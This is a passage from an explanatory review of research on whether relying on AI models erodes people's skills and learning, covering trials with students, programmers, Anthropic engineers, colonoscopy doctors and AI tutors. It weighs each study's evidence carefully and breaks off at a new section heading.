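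Some of them thought they were losing skills. "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," one said, but added that the skills were no longer needed and could come back if necessary. Another used to explore all the settings of a new tool to find out what it could do, but now asked AI how to use new tools and could no longer instantly recall such details when talking to colleagues.

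Others missed what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who hunts for a bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and gradually learns how the whole system works. With Claude, engineers could go straight to the problem. One senior engineer felt able to judge Claude's work because of years spent programming "the hard way", and thought a beginner would have to deliberately work to develop the same ability.

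Anthropic calls one of these worries the "paradox of supervision". Engineers need coding skills to check Claude's work, but they may lose those skills by having Claude do the coding. One engineer worried about this more than about losing the ability to program alone. Another sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily have solved them.

Some of their colleagues were less concerned. One said that AI still required careful thought and had made learning faster in some areas. Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts. A third objected to the idea of "getting rusty", because it assumes that programming will one day go back to how it was before AI. That is an argument that the loss doesn't matter, and the loss could still be real.

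Nobody tested these engineers, so the interviews are better evidence of what they believed about their skills than of the skills themselves. The answers weren't anonymous, which may have made people kinder about their employer's product. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and people with strong opinions may have replied sooner. The company doesn't say how many of them thought their skills were fading.

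### Did Amodei describe the research accurately?

Amodei was right about the general idea. In the Trio experiment, people who handed their work to AI learned little, while others who used the same assistant did about as well as people without it. But neither study showed "deskilling in terms of writing code", which he told Kamath the research had found.

The Trio programmers had no skill in Trio to lose, so they were more like the apprentice than the shopkeeper. Scientific American blurred the same distinction when it presented the experiment as a test of "whether skills are being lost" in computer science. The quiz also didn't test writing code. Anthropic's interviews with its engineers did concern skills they already had, but recorded only their impressions.

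His claim that only some ways of using a model cause deskilling is also stronger than Anthropic's summary. It may be true, but the evidence for it in the Trio experiment comes from 24 people who chose their own approach.

The experiment also bears on who has to be careful, which Amodei left unclear. The six patterns suggest that users can protect themselves, but the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. Shen and Tamkin gave one group an assistant that would do the whole task, encouraged them to use it and told them to hurry. The programmers didn't choose these conditions, and they learned less on average than the other group, even though many of them used the assistant thoughtfully. An employer who hands out a similar tool and sets tight deadlines creates much the same conditions, so the experiment supports Amodei's warning about careless deployment better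 than it supports his claim about different ways of using AI.

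## Do people think less well after relying on AI?

People often do think less well shortly after relying on AI. In several randomised trials, people who had practised a task with AI did worse on it alone a few minutes later than people who had practised without AI. Part of the difference was that the AI group gave up more readily, which does not necessarily mean they had become less able. There is much less evidence on whether the effect lasts. The two most relevant studies of experienced professionals, both of doctors looking for growths in the bowel, had conflicting results.

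### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In each experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to have an AI assistant, GPT-5 in a sidebar, for the first part of the session. The assistant could see each problem, so participants could ask for the answer and copy it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and had everyone answer the same three questions alone.

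Two of the experiments used fraction problems, building up from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to ones with three steps. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People could skip any question, and they knew their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

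| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI got fewer questions right in all three experiments. The effect sizes were small to moderate (0.45, 0.20 and 0.42), and all three differences were statistically significant. The AI groups also skipped more questions, although in the second experiment chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.24).

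The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. A similar gap remained among people who got all three easy problems right, who scored 78% after using AI and 85% without it.

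These scores reflect both ability and effort, because a skipped question counted as a wrong answer. If we leave out the skipped questions, the AI groups got about 71%, 79% and 83% right, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% for the others. That cuts the gaps to roughly 12, 4 and 7 points, so about a third of the difference, or slightly more, came from people skipping questions. This is only a rough estimate, because the people who skipped may have been the ones who would have struggled anyway, and there were more of them in the AI groups.

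People are also unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems, so they were warmed up, while most of the others had been copying answers. In the second experiment, one of the three test questions, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem, which would help anyone who had worked it out then. Liu and colleagues say that, at a minimum, AI took the place of practice, and their experiments support that claim better than they support deskilling.

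How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later scored 65%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, about the same as the 77% scored by people who never had AI. But the 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant scored 89%, far more than the group without AI, even though both had worked alone. Those 37 were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy questions at the start didn't pick that up. The people who asked for hints may also have been different from the start.

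The loss of persistence is the newer finding, and Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Once people have seen an AI finish a problem in seconds, working it out themselves may feel slower and harder than it used to. And people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. The experiments didn't test either explanation against the simpler one that people were annoyed at losing the AI. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples or tips and then removing it too, but losing a sidebar is very different from losing an AI that does the work for you.

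Everyone took the test straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have survived until the next morning.

### Weeks and months instead of minutes

Longer studies suggest the problem can outlast a single session. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports a trial of nearly 1,000 high-school students in which those who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 did 17% worse in a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse on a later test of what they remembered. Students in both trials were learning new material, so these are failures to develop skills.

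In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Rani and colleagues followed people who used AI repeatedly over several weeks. AI made them more accurate while they had it, but their accuracy before getting help didn't detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new questions just after using AI fell over the weeks. AI may have gradually harmed their performance, but boredom could also explain the decline, because the study had no group working without AI over the same weeks.

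*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of an online maths platform, covers a much longer period, with data from almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that were easier for students to hand to a chatbot with problems that were harder to hand over. *PAUSE* (2026), which seems to describe the same research, reports that it covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years. Study time on the problems that suited AI fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, and students later did worse on supervised questions testing retention. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. Still, a general decline in schooling or motivation wouldn't obviously affect the problems that suited AI more than the rest.

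Other trials found no harm, or even a benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which two groups with AI did better on an exercise than a group without it, but all three learned almost exactly the same amount. In another trial, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an exam taken without help by about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores).

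Pooling the results hasn't settled the matter. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program and found a small average benefit of 0.14, on a scale much like Cohen's d. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a small harm or a moderate benefit. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular classroom.

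A meta-analysis of 69 studies reported a much more positive result, an effect of 0.7 on students' "academic performance". *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) objects that the meta-analysis presented this as evidence about learning. In an example from the same article, undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work with AI's help, but their improvement shrank once the help stopped. Because the meta-analysis's average doesn't separate assisted from unassisted performance, we can't tell from it whether students learned more.

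### Essays and brain recordings

Amodei's example of careless use was students who have AI write their essays. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied something close to that at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 people write essays on SAT topics. Eighteen could use ChatGPT, 18 could use a search engine and 18 had no tools. Each person wrote under the same conditions for three sessions. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools could use ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

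While people wrote, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up electrical signals. They looked at connectivity, which is how well the signal at one electrode statistically predicts the signal at another. Kosmyna described it to WBUR (2025), an American radio station, as "which area of the brain talks to which area of the brain". Connectivity changes with what a person is doing. It doesn't measure intelligence, and a low reading isn't a sign of injury.

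People without tools had the strongest and most widespread brain connectivity, search-engine users came in the middle, and ChatGPT users had the weakest. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately. This is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT wrote much of the text, since people don't usually remember sentences they didn't write. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT users put less effort into the task, but they don't show that those users had become worse at writing.

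Only the fourth session could show whether relying on ChatGPT affects people's thinking afterwards. The former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, had weaker connectivity in two of the frequency ranges that EEG records (alpha and beta). Kosmyna and colleagues read this as a lingering effect and called it "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from software. Oertel and colleagues explain that Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 for the future cost of shipping immature code. But Kosmyna's study has very little data on later effects. The 18 people in the fourth session were split between those who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone and those who switched the other way. Nobody who had written unaided from the start wrote a fourth essay unaided, so the former ChatGPT users had no proper comparison group.

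Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise further problems in their comment on the MIT paper. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may have changed how hard people worked. The MIT paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session.

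Their objection to the brain data is more technical but matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections was stronger in fewer comparisons, but its brain activity wasn't necessarily weaker overall. In the beta range, ChatGPT users had more of these connections than people without tools. The researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining clearly how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests will produce.

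The search-engine group's results also don't fit the theory well. If relying on outside help builds up a debt, people who looked things up should have remembered their essays less well than people who used no tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to quote their essays. The problem may therefore be having the essay written for you rather than using a tool.

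Many people took the study as proof that ChatGPT rots the brain. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether AI models are making us "dumber". They ask journalists not to use words such as "stupid", "brain rot" or "damage", none of which the paper uses. The request is sensible, but the paper's own summary contributed to the headlines. It says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", which treats weaker connectivity as a kind of failure when it could just mean that the task had become easier.

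### When the AI is wrong

Amodei recommended critical thinking to avoid being fooled. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people are fooled by AI itself. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting AI's answers with little scrutiny.

In three experiments, 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Gizmodo gives an example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people are inclined to say 100. Participants had access to a chatbot that sometimes gave them a wrong answer. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI.

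People accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a report for the technology site Ars Technica. They could have checked most of these answers with a minute's thought, so accepting them was a failure of critical thinking.

However, the 73% had not necessarily stopped thinking. Psychologists designed these puzzles to mislead people, and many people get them wrong on their own. Someone who had already settled on 100 minutes and then heard the same from a chatbot would count as accepting its faulty answer. It is also reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right, and today's best models rarely fail on a puzzle like the widget one. Trusting AI is more dangerous on questions it still gets wrong, and users can't easily tell which those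 are.

The 73% also measures only what people did while they had the chatbot in front of them. It reflects their effort, and someone who doesn't bother to check a chatbot's sum may still be able to. If surrender became a habit, the skill could eventually weaken from lack of practice, but showing that would take a different experiment.

### Experienced doctors with and without AI

Nearly everyone in the studies so far was a student or a volunteer doing an unfamiliar exercise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of deskilling among experts. It covered 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's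 adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer.

Late in 2021, four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

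Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. On days without it, they may have waited for a marker to appear or looked less carefully.

Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

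The doctors' results with AI make this explanation more plausible. In the three months after the system arrived, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI and 22.4% of those they did without it. Both rates were below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues think randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Alternatively, something about the new patients or the heavier schedule may have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

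The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the study, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

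In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but preferred to call it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as examining the whole lining of the bowel. That may well be good for patients while the AI is on, but it doesn't help those examined when it is off, so van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

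A larger Norwegian trial has since looked for deskilling and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

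The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. If AI makes people less watchful only while they are used to having it, the effect would show up in Poland but could fade before anyone measured it in Norway. In that case, the doctors kept their skill but temporarily stopped applying it in full.

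But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. It didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to overlook. Its results are compatible with a modest decline, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order over many months, so improvement with experience could have hidden some harm. This matters less for the experienced doctors, who had little left to learn.

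Other evidence from medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced. Colonoscopy mostly involves looking carefully, so even a firm result there might not apply to doctors who use AI to reason about a diagnosis, let alone to lawyers or teachers.

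### Surveys of critical thinking

Surveys are the weakest evidence of how AI affects people, though they often attract the most attention because they cover everyday life. The two best known are Gerlich (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2025). Liu and colleagues class both as correlational.

Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more often had lower critical-thinking scores. Cognitive offloading statistically mediated the link: frequent users handed over more of their thinking, and people who handed over more scored lower. This doesn't show that offloading lowers critical thinking, because Gerlich collected the data at a single point in time and, as *When AI performs, what remains?* points out, such a survey can't establish cause. The same pattern could appear if people who dislike hard thinking were more drawn to AI, or if something else, such as age or education, affected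 both AI use and scores.

Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. They were probably right, since people usually use AI to save effort, such as by drafting a report in ten minutes instead of two hours. But this doesn't show that they would now write a worse report alone, and people are not well placed to judge that about themselves. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, people scored higher with AI than they later did without it, so anyone judging their own ability by their recent work with AI might not notice a decline.

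*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of students, proposes that small losses might build up through a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand work to AI, get worse at doing it themselves, and so need AI more. The survey covered 299 STEM students, according to Oertel and colleagues. More senior students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful with it, which counts against the idea that people grow out of bad habits.

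The cycle is plausible, and the drop in persistence that Liu and colleagues found could be the start of it. But the students' answers came from a survey, which can't show anyone getting worse. To see that, researchers would have to follow the same students for a year or more and compare them with similar students who didn't use AI. The researchers might struggle to find that comparison group, as METR did with programmers.

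## Which ways of using AI preserve or build skill?

People are most likely to learn with AI when they still do the part of the work they want to get better at. In randomised trials, chatbots that would give students the answer sometimes reduced what they could later do alone, while AI tutors that made students work through problems often increased it. At least for people who are learning something, then, Amodei's word "carelessly" has a fairly definite meaning, which is letting AI do the part they are trying to learn. There is much less evidence on how an experienced adult should use AI to keep a skill.

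### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

The trial in which students did 17% worse on a maths exam after practising with GPT-4 also tested a chatbot that gave hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

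The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. The other two also had a GPT-4 chatbot, but with different instructions, which the students never saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbot's instructions were to tutor the student but also to do as the student asked, so it would usually give a solution on request. The second chatbot's instructions were to ask what the student had already tried, give as little help as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave this second chatbot the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

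| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's score is the average without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both groups were ahead. The students also misjudged the chatbots' effects. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought it had helped them do better on the exam.

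The 17% drop is relative to a low average score, so the harm was smaller than it sounds. The ordinary chatbot lowered students' scores by about 5 points out of 100, a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The hint-giving chatbot seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't teach students anything extra. Its estimated effect on the exam was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better.

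The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in giving hints. Students most often asked the ordinary one "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes hurt students on the exam. Students scored lower on practice problems where the chatbot's reasoning was often wrong, but there was no clear sign that they did worse on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch, so most students were probably copying its answers.

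The students had a reason to copy, since practice scores counted towards their grades. A student who copied from one of today's much stronger models would get better practice marks, but there is no reason to expect that they would learn more. Both groups with a chatbot used the same model for the same problems, and the difference in their exam results came from decisions researchers and teachers made for them.

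### Working alone before asking for help

Another way to discourage people from handing over their work is to charge them for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested this in the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier. Its 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes before and after a 20-minute phase in which some could ask for help.

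The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to no help, 43 to help that cost 0.1 of a point per request, and 39 to help that cost 0.18. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth a few cents, and each request revealed the correct position of one object. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, so errors were not a complication as they were in the Turkish trial.

People with cheap help asked for it about twice as often as those with expensive help, 6.7 times on average compared with 3.3. They also improved least between the first phase and the last, getting faster by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those without AI. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but those with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those without AI took 92 and those with expensive help took 87.

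This is the pattern one would expect if easy help displaces practice, but most of the evidence for it is weak. The differences in requests and in improvement were significant only on a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. The difference in final solving times was clearer (p of about 0.01 or less).

Those who asked for help did worse afterwards, but the number of requests didn't predict how much someone improved once the researchers allowed for starting ability. The share of time people spent working alone before first asking for help on a puzzle did predict improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, one more minute of solo work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster solutions.

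This makes "try it yourself first" a more promising rule than "use AI less". But the link was barely statistically significant, and nobody assigned people to wait before asking. People who like puzzles may both persist longer and learn more.

### What supervised contests can reveal

Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of years of practice with AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users practise there unsupervised and are free to use AI. Some also reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants normally sit these finals in person, under supervision and without AI.

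A programmer who pastes in AI's solutions can have the same practice record as one who uses AI for hints, but has much less skill to rely on in a supervised contest and is unlikely to get through the qualifying rounds. If that is right, finalists should mostly be people who used AI to help them practise, while the wider Codeforces population also includes people who used it instead of practising.

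Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for three habits that AI use would probably produce: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem, and resubmitting less often within half an hour of a failure. Before AI tools arrived, higher-rated users showed these habits slightly less than others did, which suggests the habits aren't just signs of a good programmer.

Among users who hadn't reached either contest, those who showed the habits more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the habits was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300 across all users. Among those who had reached a contest, there was no clear link. Among university finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools became available, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards these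 habits did slightly better in the finals. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had filtered out people who let AI do their practice. That fits all three results, but other explanations are possible. Finalists often have coaches and teammates, who may keep them practising properly whatever tools they use. Finalists were also more likely to drop out of the analysis because they had stopped practising on the site. When Yao included more of the less active users, the link between these habits and slower improvement appeared among contestants too.

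The habits may not reflect AI use. They didn't suddenly become more common when ChatGPT came out, and the gap between newer and older users was largest on the problems AI handled worst. So the study is more useful for showing why people need to be tested without AI than for measuring how much harm AI does.

Yao also describes an encouraging precedent from chess. In a 2023 study, Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computer served as an opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and they couldn't use it in tournaments. An AI model that writes a whole program leaves the learner with much less to do.

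### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

A tutor can also leave the learner to do the work. The most famous trial of AI tutoring took place in a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom-built AI tutor with classes in which students solved and discussed problems instead of mainly listening. Over two weeks, each of the 194 students had one lesson with the tutor and one in class. One lesson covered surface tension and the other fluid flow. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

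Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course engagement doubled* (2024) reports that Miller called the result "shocking" because the course used for comparison was already very well taught. But the researchers had designed the tutor around the same teaching methods as the classes, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. The study also covered only two lessons, too few to measure how much students would remember at the end of a course. The researchers thought AI tutoring would be most useful for introducing difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problems and group work.

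*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, which measured learning over whole terms among 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and maths courses. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, then randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. They measured learning with exams taken without AI, and compared the results with those from earlier years.

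Exam scores in the classes with AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true benefit could be very small or fairly large. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median gain of 0.10 in randomised trials of other school programmes. The research team included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial.

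The instructors built many tools, including coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most had students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. But one professor changed a chatbot's instructions several times, and it still "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

The trial had many students, but it was too small to show which tools helped because the researchers randomised classes and had only a few dozen to compare. The instructors also spent time working out where students struggled and redesigned their courses accordingly, which may have improved the teaching even if the AI added little. The comparison classes had not yet been redesigned, so some of the gain could have come from the instructors' extra work.

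A third trial, *StudentBench* (2026), randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study. The AI tutors chose what to teach, planned lessons and wrote practice problems with little guidance from the researchers. Students gained about as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones, though the researchers counted any difference within 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent.

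AI can also help by deciding what a student should practise next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an AI tutor that adapted the order of problems to each student with one that gave everybody the same order. Students with the adaptive tutor scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the result shows the benefit of adapting the order of problems, not of AI tutoring itself.

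AI can also advise a human tutor, in which case the student may never use it directly. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested one such system, Tutor CoPilot, in a trial with more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students. Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a maths topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the system asked more probing questions, which suggests that the AI led them to make students think more.

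There is less evidence on practical skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of simulated surgery and found that trainees taught by AI did slightly better than those taught by experts. But the studies had only 268 participants in total, and the reviewers had low confidence in the result.

### Which habits seem to matter

People can also learn from an ordinary chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. They had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, including ChatGPT, however they liked. A week later, those who had been allowed to use AI scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without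 it.

This differs from the Turkish result partly because of what the students did with the chatbot. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only for help, mostly explanations, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. The essays from that 9% scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay alone a week later.

The reversal is striking, but the 9% was probably only six or seven people, who chose for themselves how to use the AI. The categories are also less clear than they sound. The July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* put 32% of AI users in the group that had AI do the work, while the later version, which also has a category for students who used AI both ways, put only 9% there.

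Experiments that randomly assign people to be steered towards one way of using AI avoid the problem of self-selection. The Middlebury researchers found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. Each compared learners who received some form of steering with learners who had the same AI tool, or the same underlying model, without it.

| What the researchers added | Later test scores, compared with AI alone |
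|---|---|
| A tutoring prompt that withholds answers (the Turkish trial) | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Written guidance on how to use AI | 0.22 higher in one experiment, no higher in another |
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 higher |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| A tutor with built-in support | No detectable difference |

These results compare two ways of using AI, and the better one may still be no better than using none. In the Turkish trial, the 0.18 is only the harm that the hint-giving chatbot avoided. The mixed results for written guidance are also a reason not to rely on advice. In the experiment where guidance failed, students pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

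Getting hints before answers has the best randomised support, though it doesn't always seem to help (fifth row). The support for attempting a problem first is mostly observational. It includes the logic puzzles and a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* summarises. AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same as non-users. The Turkish hint-giving chatbot also prompted students to try first, but it had so many other features that nobody can say how much this one contributed.

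The evidence for asking AI to explain things is also mainly observational. It comes from the Middlebury students, the programmers who used AI in the Trio experiment, and the people who asked for hints in the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. A learner can read an explanation without understanding it, so it helps to check that understanding by explaining the work to someone else.

Mentors in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced programmers on open-source projects, have had to do more of this checking. In *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one mentor describes choosing an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then finding that the applicant couldn't use basic programming tools. Some organisations now judge newcomers partly by whether they can explain their code. That can fail when the conversation is in writing. Another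 mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply.

Practising later without AI makes sense because, like contests without AI, it shows people what they can do alone. But none of the experiments described here assigned some AI users to practise regularly without it and others not to, so we don't know how much practice would preserve a skill.

The same tool may also affect beginners and experts differently. Yao cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts they wrote with it, but on a later task without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had access to it. The junior lawyers showed no average gain, and more of their work was either good or poor. Some may have learned from the AI while others let it replace their practice, though the researchers couldn't predict who would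 do which.

On this evidence, careless use means having AI do the part of a task that one is trying to learn, or needs to understand to judge the result, without ever finding out what one can do alone. A school or company deploys AI carelessly if it gives learners a tool that does their practice for them and then judges their progress by work they did with it. How often someone uses AI doesn't determine whether they use it carelessly, since even a person who uses it once a week can be careless if that is the only time they practise.

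### When it is fine to delegate everything

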